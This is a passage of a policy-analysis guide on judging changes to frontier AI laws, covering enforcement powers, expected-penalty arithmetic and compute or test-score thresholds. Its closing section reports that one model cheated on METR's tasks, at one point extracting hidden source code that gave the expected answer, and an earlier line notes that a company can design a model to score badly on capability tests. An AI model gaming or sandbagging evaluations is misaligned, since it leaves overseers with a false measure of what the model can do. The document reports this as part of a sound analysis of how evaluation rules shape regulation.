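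The audit therefore needs its own row, as a check on compliance. If California adopted the Illinois text, its levels for model testing would stay the same but it would add the audit, so the change would count as progress on testing duties. That progress could be valuable, since an auditor with access to unredacted documents can find out whether the company ran the tests it promised.

Policy databases can obscure this difference. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, labels the RAISE Act a "testing requirement" and gives the Illinois law the same label in *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The label helps readers find laws but isn't useful for ranking them.

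### Enforcement powers

An authority may be able to demand information, inspect a company, order changes, fine it, or stop or withdraw a model. It can have a severe power without the milder ones, so the reviewer should treat these powers as a list, as with scope, rather than a scale of severity. Enforcement powers are stronger if the new policy keeps every power on the old list, reduces none, and adds or increases at least one.

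| Power | New York as passed | New York as amended | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The attorney general could see the safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required | Regular summaries, and a new office that can add reporting duties by rule | Through investigations |
| Inspect | None in the Act | None in the Act | Fact-finding investigations |
| Order changes | Through a court injunction | None in the Act | Corrective orders |
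| Fine | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 30 million won (about $21,000) |
| Stop or withdraw | Through a court injunction | None on safety grounds | The ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety |

New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%. Under the original Act, a developer that committed five violations risked penalties of up to $130 million ($10 million for the first and $30 million for each of the other four). Under the amended Act, the maximum for five violations is $13 million. The Illinois law sets the same limits as the amended Act. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, or $5 million for five.

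The amendment also removed the attorney general's express right under the Act to seek an injunction, a court order that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Other state laws may still provide that remedy, since the Act doesn't change them. The amended Act prohibits a large developer from operating without a current disclosure statement, a form of registration. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can fine an unregistered developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

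Commentators described this amendment in opposite ways, and both descriptions are accurate. The headline of MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) refers to the new reporting and registration duties, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports the lower penalties and later start date. On enforcement, New York gained an office with rule-making powers, but its fines became much smaller. The old and new lists of enforcement powers therefore can't be ranked against each other, though few people would call the new one stronger.

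South Korea's powers are hard to rank for another reason. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry can suspend an unsafe service, which New York's office can't do, but the maximum fine would be trivial for a large company. For a business that earns 10 billion won a year from a Korean AI service, a one-month suspension would cost about 830 million won in revenue, almost 28 times the maximum fine. A reviewer who looked only at fines would record a large increase if a government multiplied its fines by ten but gave up its power to suspend services.

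Authorities also learn about violations from employees, so whistleblower protection belongs under the power to get information. Summaries of these protections can be wrong, so the reviewer should check the statutes. California's SB 53 and the Illinois Act both require, in nearly the same words, an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, but Davis Wright Tremaine states that Illinois goes beyond California by requiring them. SB 53 also lets a court award legal fees to employees who win a retaliation case, which the whistleblower section of the Illinois Act does not mention.

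### Expected penalties

A high maximum fine does little to deter companies if the authority rarely imposes it. A reviewer can roughly estimate deterrence by calculating the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that a violator will have to pay it.

Suppose a law caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover, and a company that breaks the law has a 20 per cent chance of paying the maximum. The expected penalty is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent of turnover. The government then doubles the cap to 6 per cent but cuts the authority's staff, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. The expected penalty is now 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 per cent of turnover, so the new law is a weaker deterrent despite its higher cap.

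For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the expected penalty has fallen from €60 million to €30 million. If skipping the required tests would save the company €40 million, it could have expected to lose €20 million by skipping them under the old cap, but can expect to gain €10 million under the new one. The authority would need to impose the 6 per cent fine in 10 per cent of cases to bring the expected penalty back to €60 million.

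The same arithmetic applies to New York. After a tenfold cut in the maximum penalty for a first violation, the chance of paying must be ten times higher to keep the expected penalty the same. If the state would have penalised 5 per cent of violators at the original maximum, it must now penalise 50 per cent. If it would have penalised more than 10 per cent, enforcement could not make up the difference, because the state would now have to penalise more than 100 per cent.

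These calculations leave a lot out. Authorities often fine companies less than the maximum, so the typical fine is a better figure than the cap when there are past cases to draw on. Companies also care about bad publicity and legal costs, and a cautious board may fear a small chance of a very large fine more than the expected penalty suggests. The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a penalty is under a new law. In that case, the reviewer should rank the powers and caps as written and publish the expected penalty for several assumed likelihoods. The uncertainty doesn't matter if the ranking is the same for all of them.

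A cap of 3 per cent of turnover exceeds a fixed cap of $1 million for any company with turnover above about $33 million. The large developers under SB 53 all have turnover above $500 million, so switching to the percentage would raise the maximum penalty for all of them. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the fixed cap is 0.002 per cent of turnover.

### Budget, staff and use

The chance of a penalty depends on whether the authority has the money, people and willingness to act. A state should therefore report the authority's budget, the number of technical posts it has filled, the investigations it has opened, and the orders and fines it has issued. The reviewer can record these beside the list of powers, so that a longer list doesn't hide a cut in staff.

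The amended RAISE Act requires the department to divide the cost of administering the Act among the large developers. The Illinois law has a similar fee, but SB 53 does not. The fees make it more likely that someone will read the reports, though the attorney general still has to sue for the larger penalties in all three states.

South Korea has granted enforcement powers but postponed most of their use. Article 43(1) allows fines in three situations, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*: when a business fails to give users the required notice about AI, when a large foreign business fails to appoint a local representative, and when a business disobeys a corrective order. By that account, a developer that neglects its safety duties can be fined only if it then disobeys a ministry order to correct the failure.

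In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. The US government's International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is also deferring investigations, except in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim add that the deferral includes corrective orders. The ministry must issue a corrective order before it can impose a fine for unsafe practices, so it will seldom take even that step for at least the first year.

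IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* describes the grace period as "multi-year" and as part of a deliberate effort to neutralise the law. "Multi-year" may turn out to be right, but the ministry has committed only to a minimum of one year. The ministry's stated reason for the grace period is to limit confusion while companies prepare. Whatever the motive, the grace period belongs in the timetable on the state's form. If the baseline were no AI law, the Act would still be stronger, because it gives the ministry powers that it can begin to use without further legislation.

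### Increases that exist only on paper

Some new rules raise a policy's level without changing what any company does. A common sign is a duty with no usable standard. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any. If the profession has none for frontier AI by 2028, two auditors could check different things at the same company. According to the Stimson Center, the ministry in South Korea planned to finish the decree, with examples of high-impact AI and further guidelines, by December 2025, the month before the Act took effect. Businesses could hardly prepare for the Act's duties until they knew whether their products were covered.

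A duty may also carry no penalty. All three American state laws require smaller frontier developers to publish a basic report at release and to report critical safety incidents, but the main civil penalties apply only to large developers. The wider scope of New York's amended Act therefore counts for less. A reviewer should also count rules only once they are adopted, not when a regulator gains the power to make them. New York's office, for example, "may consider" additional reporting requirements.

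A government can also require what companies already do. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the new duty changed little for them on the day it began. But they can no longer stop publishing whenever they like, and the legislature found that some other developers were not reporting enough. A reviewer should count such a duty as an increase and note that its main effect is to prevent backsliding.

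Enforcement powers need the same scrutiny. An authority that gains the right to inspect models can't do much with it if it has no engineers. If it has to ask the company it is investigating for computing time, it may be able to run only the tests the company is willing to support. Larger fines have little effect if the government has suspended fines.

To check a doubtful increase, the reviewer can ask the state to name the date when a particular developer will have to act differently and the official who would notice if it didn't. The increase counts if the state can name both. Otherwise, the reviewer should record the change as enacted but not yet effective, and check again on the later date in the state's form. Every new authority starts without staff or a record of cases, so these signs are a reason to check again but don't prove that the government was insincere.

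The same standard applies to the old policy. A government that repeals a power will often argue that nobody ever used it. Lack of use may lower the expected penalty under the old policy, perhaps almost to zero, but a later government could have hired the staff and used the power without passing a new law. After the repeal, it would have to pass one first, so the reviewer should still record a loss.

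## Judging a change in a compute threshold

Raising a compute threshold is a recalibration if the new threshold still catches the kind of models the old one was meant to catch, and a regression if it doesn't. Suppose a state raises its threshold after better training methods let developers build capable models with less compute. If the threshold was meant to catch every model above a certain level of capability, the state should have lowered it, so the rise is a regression. If it was meant to catch only models close to the largest in existence, the state should raise it as those models grow, and raising it by less than they have grown tightens the policy.

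### What the threshold holds constant

Take a state that sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP and raises it to 10^26 three years later.

If the threshold tracks capability, the reviewer needs the yearly efficiency gain, E, which is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. At a gain of 3, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today will take 3 × 10^24 next year and 10^24 the year after. A threshold that starts at T0 must therefore fall after t years to

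T(t) = T0 / E^t

The compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, or 27 over three years, so the threshold should have fallen from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The state raised it to 10^26 instead. A developer can now train a model with just under 10^26 FLOP and have no duties, although an equally capable model would have taken about 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP at the start. Measured in starting-year compute, the threshold is 270 times higher than it was.

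If the threshold is meant to stay in proportion to the largest training runs, it must grow as fast as they do. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five a year over the past decade. At five times a year, the old threshold of 10^25 should have risen by a factor of 125 over three years, to 1.25 × 10^27. The state's new threshold of 10^26 is 12.5 times lower than that, so by this measure the rise makes the policy stricter.

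That verdict holds as long as the largest runs have grown by more than about 2.15 times a year, which compounds to a factor of about 10 over three years. Growth may fall below that rate. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, thought that growth in the main stage of training had already slowed from about five times a year. If the largest runs only doubled each year, a threshold that kept the same distance from them would be 8 × 10^25, so 10^26 would be slightly too high. The reviewer should therefore look up the largest run on each date rather than rely on a growth rate from earlier years.

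A threshold can also track what a covered model costs to train, so that small developers stay exempt. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 2.8 in three years, so a threshold of 10^25 would have to rise to 2.8 × 10^25 to cover runs of the same cost. A training run at 10^26 would cost about 3.5 times as much as a run at the old threshold did three years earlier, so raising the threshold to 10^26 would loosen the policy.

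Finally, a state may want to keep the number of covered models steady, perhaps because its regulator can only handle a limited number. The threshold that does this depends on what developers release, so no formula can give it. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy covered ten models at the start, and that three years later the tenth-largest model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The state could raise its threshold to just under 2 × 10^26 and still cover ten models. A threshold of 10^26 would be stricter because it would cover more than ten.

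| What the threshold tracks | Assumption | Threshold needed after three years | A threshold of 10^26 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10^23 | Looser, by a factor of 270 |
| Training cost | Operations per dollar double every two years | 2.8 × 10^25 | Looser, by a factor of 3.5 |
| Number of covered models | The tenth-largest model took 2 × 10^26 (invented) | 2 × 10^26 | Stricter, by a factor of 2 |
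| Distance from the largest runs | The largest runs grow 5 times a year | 1.25 × 10^27 | Stricter, by a factor of 12.5 |

A government might object that it cares about risk, not capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that efficiency gains only set an upper limit on how fast a threshold has to fall to keep risk constant. A model of a given capability can do less harm if society gets better at defending itself, for instance if software companies use AI to find and fix flaws in their own products. The argument is fair but needs a lot of evidence. In the example, the state would have to show that a model at the new threshold is no more dangerous today than a model at the old threshold was three years ago, even though building the new model back then would have taken 270 times as much compute.

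### The access and performance effects

Heim and Pilz distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that a given capability gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The cost of training a program to classify images from a standard collection with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, because methods improved and hardware got cheaper. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

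A dangerous capability is likely to appear first at a company with a very large budget and spread to smaller developers later. Heim and Pilz call this interval a critical period, during which governments can prepare defences.

People who want to lower a compute threshold and people who want to raise it can both cite gains in efficiency, because those gains have two effects. The access effect is that smaller developers can later reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold that tracks capability has to fall to keep covering them. The performance effect is that the developers with the largest runs reach new capabilities first. A threshold that tracks distance from the largest runs therefore rises with those runs, which keeps the regulator's attention on the companies that will meet each new danger first, and it no longer covers older capabilities as they spread.

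Whether a rising threshold can safely release smaller developers from their duties depends on the capability. Suppose a model that could help someone attack computer networks initially takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the threshold. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the same capability takes about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. A small developer who builds such a model then may add little risk if network operators have used that time to repair their systems. But Heim and Pilz warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model. In those fields, a threshold that rises with the largest training runs would release developers from their duties while the danger remained.

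A state can set two thresholds instead of choosing what a single one should track. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) describes a 2024 American proposal under which developers of smaller models would register them and run standard tests, while developers of the largest models would need a safety plan and a permit. The lower threshold could track capability, and the upper one could track distance from the largest training runs. A reviewer would judge each threshold separately, because a state could lower one and raise the other.

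### Estimates of the efficiency gain

The gain of 3 in the example is at the bottom of the published range. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over two years, those rates compound to factors of 9 and 3,600.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold that keeps capability constant after three years | Compute a model at 10^26 would have needed at the start | Increase over the old bar |
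|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 270 times |
| 10 | 10^22 | 10^29 | 10,000 times |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^31 | 2.2 million times |

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things, including progress on different tasks. Heim and Pilz report that the compute needed for the image test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which is about a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year. There is no reason to expect chatbots to improve at the same pace.

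The estimate also depends on when in training a researcher measures. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it (post-training). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. An estimate based on pre-training alone leaves out this improvement. If refinements worth a factor of 20 arrived over three years, they would multiply the yearly gain by about 2.7, raising an estimate of 3-fold a year to about 8-fold.

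Distillation can widen the gap further, because the developer benefits from compute that someone else has already used to train the larger model. A study that measures the least compute needed to reach a certain score will count this as a gain in efficiency, but a study limited to models trained from scratch won't. A safety threshold should probably be judged by the measure that includes distillation, since a model is just as dangerous if its developer copied some of its abilities from another model.

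An annual rate of efficiency improvement may also not last. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the constant-capability threshold would fall within three years to an amount of compute that, on Heim and Koessler's figures, a single Nvidia A100 (an older AI chip) could supply in less than two days. No regulator could monitor every computer with a chip like that. Barnett expects regulation by compute to become infeasible if efficiency keeps improving, for example once one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. That point is much further off under the low estimate.

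A reviewer can judge a raised threshold without settling on one estimate of efficiency gains. If efficiency has improved at all, the threshold must fall to capture the same capability, so raising it is a regression under every estimate. The estimates matter more when a state has lowered its threshold and wants credit for it. A cut from 10^25 to 10^24 over three years is enough only if efficiency improved by a factor of no more than about 2.15 a year. Barnett's whole range is above that, so by those estimates even this tenfold cut would be too small.

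### How many models each threshold covers

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various thresholds by the end of 2028. They started from total global AI compute, which they expect to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. They assumed developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among large and small models, following the pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

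In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 (90 per cent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). A rule that instead covered each new model using at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, according to the median forecast.

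These figures are not direct counts of the models a law would cover. Kumar and Manning note that the figures include models that developers release only in other countries, and leave out models that other companies have modified. The figures may also be too low, because Kumar and Manning's database contains only notable models.

The coverage-set test compares the old and new policies' coverage sets, which are the lists of actual models or developers that each policy would bring under its duties on the same date. On the median forecast, a state that raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 at the end of 2028 would cut its list from 165 models to 81. The change would remove 84 models, even though the list would still be longer than the 30-model list of April 2025.

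A count alone can still mislead, because the 84 might include dozens of near-identical chatbots, or an inexpensive copy of a model that can help someone make a pathogen. The reviewer should name the models that drop off, say who develops them and report what tests have found. The list should also include any model that the authority has designated individually. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated in the EU.

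A list of the models above a compute threshold will be uncertain, because many developers don't disclose their training compute. The Stack reports that the research group Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be above it. If all 126 were above it, the list would be more than 60 per cent longer. The reviewer should count the certain and possible cases separately, and check whether including the possible ones changes the verdict.

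### The dispute over the EU's threshold

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from 2023, and people have argued over it almost since it took effect. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking into account developments such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency.

That wording is compatible with at least three of the constants. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes the same compute cheaper, which affects who can afford to cross the threshold but not what their models can do. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding. "The state of the art" seems to mean the most advanced models of the day, which would imply raising the threshold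 as those models grow.

Heim and Koessler favour the last reading, on which the threshold has to move with the frontier. The Act uses the threshold only to presume that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They argue that legislators who meant the most advanced models of 2024 would have given a date.

If the threshold is meant to track the largest training run, a reviewer can compare the two before and after the change. Kumar and Manning list Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the largest model of 2023, so the original threshold of 10^25 was a fifth of the largest run. A new threshold of 10^26 would keep that ratio if the largest run had reached 5 × 10^26, and would be stricter if the largest run were larger. If the threshold is meant to track capability instead, any increase weakens the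 policy.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself without reopening the AI Act. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

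The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also wanted a change. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties. They feared that hundreds of models would soon exceed 10^25. They listed four remedies:

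- updating the threshold
- giving providers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption
- exploring thresholds based on other factors, including capabilities
- announcing that the Commission would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models

MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised this as a call to increase the threshold, although the experts wrote "updating". The inference is reasonable, since they complained that the threshold would catch too many models, but their other three remedies would narrow the duties without changing the number. The difference matters under a progression rule because a provider who contests the presumption has to show that its own model lacks the capabilities in question, while a higher threshold removes the presumption for every model below it without requiring any such evidence.

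By 2026 the Commission had still not decided whether to update the compute threshold. Its February list of priorities included a review of the threshold but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The July amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep up with new developments, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). No delegated act seems to have changed the threshold by then.

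An unchanged threshold becomes stricter relative to the largest training runs, because more of the largest models come under the duties each year. It also becomes looser relative to capability, because developers can build increasingly capable models just below the threshold without any duties unless the Commission designates those models.

### Raising, lowering or abandoning the threshold

The most practical argument for raising a threshold is that regulators have too few people. The EU's evaluation unit has 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, whereas the code's drafters had wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100. If all 165 models in the 2028 forecast came under the EU's rules, each of the 36 people would be responsible for four or five models. A threshold of 10^26 would reduce that to about two.

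Regulators who are short of staff can also set priorities. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, says the Commission should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. If it did this but kept the threshold, the other providers would still have to test their models and report accidents, and the Commission could turn its attention to any of them if something went wrong.

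Another argument concerns the burden on developers. As training gets cheaper, start-ups and university groups can cross a threshold that once affected only the richest companies. Heim and Koessler take this concern seriously, but note that the same gains in efficiency are also a reason to lower the threshold. They also point out that a regulator that raises the threshold to spare small developers accepts more risk for society, because cheaper hardware doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any less dangerous.

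A regulator might also raise the threshold because it has learned that models just above it are harmless. Governments imposed these duties because large models might be dangerous, without proof that they were. Heim and Koessler accept that good evidence of safety would justify a higher threshold, as do Pistillo and colleagues. But such evidence goes out of date. Suppose thorough tests this year clear every model up to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained with that much compute in three years will be as capable as one that would take 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP today, and this year's tests did not cover models that capable. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since testers may not find the right way to bring it out.

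The main argument for lowering a threshold is that dangerous capabilities come to require less compute. Barnett considers a ban on training above a certain amount of compute, which is stricter than the EU's regime, and argues that governments must lower the limit once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Pistillo and colleagues add that a low threshold leaves a margin for post-training, which by their figures can improve a model as much as multiplying its original training compute by 5 to 30. They also argue that open-weight models may need a lower threshold, because anyone can train them further and nobody can withdraw them. The drawback of a low threshold is that it covers many harmless models, whose developers then do unnecessary work.

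Some critics would rather give up compute thresholds altogether. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls them "unidimensional" and regards them as a departure from the technologically neutral approach with which the AI Act began. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reports that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning are all undermining them. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward.)

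A deeper difficulty is that a training compute threshold doesn't count inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Newer models get better answers by using more of it. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute would be well below thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but it would perform like a model above both.

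Many methods of using extra inference compute stop improving results after a certain point, and the extra compute helps much more with mathematics and programming than with other tasks. The user also has to pay for it every time, so few people could run a model this way at scale. But an attacker may need only one good answer. Ord explains that adding inference to the threshold would not solve the problem, because whether a model crossed it would depend on how people used the model, which a developer can't know in advance. He suggests a second, lower threshold for models that developers have trained to use extra inference, but thinks it would be complicated to apply.

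Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter because outsiders can check it, whereas a company can choose easy capability tests or design a model to do badly on them. This defence is convincing for a policy that uses compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not for one that relies on compute alone. If a state replaces its compute threshold with another kind of trigger, none of the calculations here apply, and the reviewer has to compare the models that each trigger covers.

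### Changing what counts as training compute

A state can make its compute threshold stricter or looser without changing the number, by changing which compute developers have to count. According to Heim and Koessler, an explanatory passage in the AI Act (recital 111) includes compute from all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, which they consider easier to measure and better supported by research.

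Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training a model and 3 × 10^24 on everything else. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the law counted only pre-training, the model would fall below the threshold. For a developer with this mix, that change would have the same effect as raising the threshold to 1.375 × 10^25.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought it made little difference whether a threshold counted all training compute or only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they knew. The difference has probably grown since. Later that year OpenAI introduced o1, whose performance improved with more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and Ord describes how developers could also run existing models at length to produce training data for new ones. If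 a developer used as much compute on these stages as on pre-training, a switch to counting only pre-training would double the effective threshold.

A threshold's reach also depends on which operations it counts. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, which use numbers with a decimal point, while the American executive order of 2023 counted integer operations as well. Nearly all training now uses floating-point operations, but if a developer trained a large model mostly with integer operations, it could report very little compute under a law that counts only floating-point ones.

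A compute threshold can rise over time if the law also sets a minimum cost. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that compute cost more than $100 million. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million in the first year, and prices halve every two years. Four years later, the same compute would cost $25 million. The effective threshold would have quadrupled without an amendment, because only models trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations would meet the cost condition.

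To catch changes like these, the reviewer should calculate each listed model's training compute under both the old and new counting rules. If a model moves from one side of the threshold to the other, the new rule has changed which models trigger the policy.

### A decision rule

The reviewer first finds out what the old policy committed the state to hold constant. This commitment must date from before the change, for the same reason as the other entries on the state's form. If the old policy contains no such commitment, the reviewer should assume that capability is to be held constant, since a safety policy regulates models because of what they can do.

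The reviewer next calculates the updated threshold, which is what the old threshold would be on the day the state adopts the new policy if the state had adjusted it to keep the chosen quantity constant. If a rate is uncertain, the reviewer does this with a low and a high estimate, then compares the new threshold with both results.

| New threshold | Verdict on the trigger |
|---|---|
| Below the updated threshold | Progress |
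| About equal to it | Recalibration |
| Above it, and the state raised the number or left it unchanged | Regression if the state raised it or had a duty to lower it; otherwise no change |
| Above it, although the state lowered the number | Incomplete recalibration, which doesn't count as progress |

An incomplete recalibration covers more models than the old threshold would have, so it would be harsh to treat it as a cut. But it can still miss models as capable as those the policy once covered, so it doesn't go beyond the state's earlier commitment either. If the state had promised to keep the covered level of capability constant, it has also broken that promise, and the reviewer should say so.

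Two states could both raise their thresholds from 10^25 to 10^26 and get opposite verdicts. If the first state's law tied the threshold to the largest training run, and those runs grew fivefold each year, the updated threshold after three years would be 1.25 × 10^27. The change to 10^26 would then count as progress because the new threshold is lower than that. If the second state's law gave only a number, the reviewer would assume that the threshold was meant to track a constant level of capability and record a regression. The second state may have had good reasons for the change, such as a shortage of staff, but these bear on the separate question of whether it can justify the regression, which courts have also faced over raised thresholds in environmental law.

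In both cases the reviewer should publish which models are covered under the old threshold, the updated threshold and the new threshold. The first state's change is progress measured against its commitment, but its duties no longer apply to some models they covered the day before, and other governments should be able to see which ones. If a formula in the law moves the threshold automatically, the state has not changed its policy, so the reviewer only needs to judge changes to the formula.

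A state can supply most of the evidence in advance by adding these entries to the form it files with its current policy.

| Entry | What the state files |
|---|---|
| What the threshold tracks | Capability, distance from the largest run, number of models or training cost, with the formula for updating it |
| Counting rule | Which stages of training and which kinds of operation count, and any second condition such as cost |
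| Efficiency gain | A low and a high yearly estimate, with what each one measures |
| Largest training run | Its size on the date of each policy, and the source |
| List of models | Every model above the old, updated and new thresholds, with uncertain cases marked |
| Models that lose their duties | The developer of each, the test results and whether anyone can download it |
| Reasons for a rise | Staff numbers, compliance costs or evidence of safety, if the state relies on them |
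| Next review | A fixed date |

The fixed review date is worth insisting on. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study which found that American federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. If a state leaves an entry blank, the reviewer can use the published estimate least favourable to it, which gives the state a reason to collect its own figures.

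## Judging changes to capability, revenue and designation triggers

A government can use a model's capabilities, its developer's revenue or an official designation as the trigger instead of training compute. Each of these can cover more or fewer models from year to year even if the law's text doesn't change. The reviewer has to separate that drift from the changes the government made, and also needs a way to compare policies that use different kinds of trigger.

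### Fixed test scores

A trigger set at a fixed test score covers more models as scores rise. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025 the best model scored about 5 per cent, and by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A law covering any model that scored above 50 per cent would have covered none at the launch and at least two by September 2026. The second is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 88 per cent according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post.

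A fixed score keeps the covered level of capability constant, and the reviewer assumes a trigger should do this unless the state has committed to something else. The state therefore doesn't need to update the score and earns no credit when more models pass it. Raising the score to 90 per cent to keep the list short would be a regression.

A change to the test can also bring a model under a trigger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a new version, released in June 2026, corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Suppose a model had solved all 31 sound problems but received no credit for the 19 faulty ones. It would have scored 62 per cent on the original set. On the corrected set of 43, it would score 72 per cent even if it failed all 12 corrected problems. A trigger at 70 per cent would now cover the model, although neither the model nor the law had changed.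 The corrections may also account for some of the rise from 5 to 97.6 per cent.

The number of attempts allowed can also affect whether a model meets a capability trigger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent of the problems in each of two runs, but not all the same ones. It solved 17 per cent in at least one run. A 15 per cent trigger would have covered the model only if the law allowed two attempts at each problem.

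A capability trigger should therefore name the version of the test, the grading method and the number of attempts. If a state moves to a harder test, the reviewer can run the same models on both. Suppose the old trigger was 50 per cent, and models that score 50 per cent on the old test score about 8 per cent on the new one. A new trigger at 8 per cent would be a recalibration, and one at 20 per cent would be a regression.

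### Scoring rules and uncertain results

The nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its "50% time horizon" is the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR scored its attempts to cheat.

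| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Would a 24-hour trigger cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

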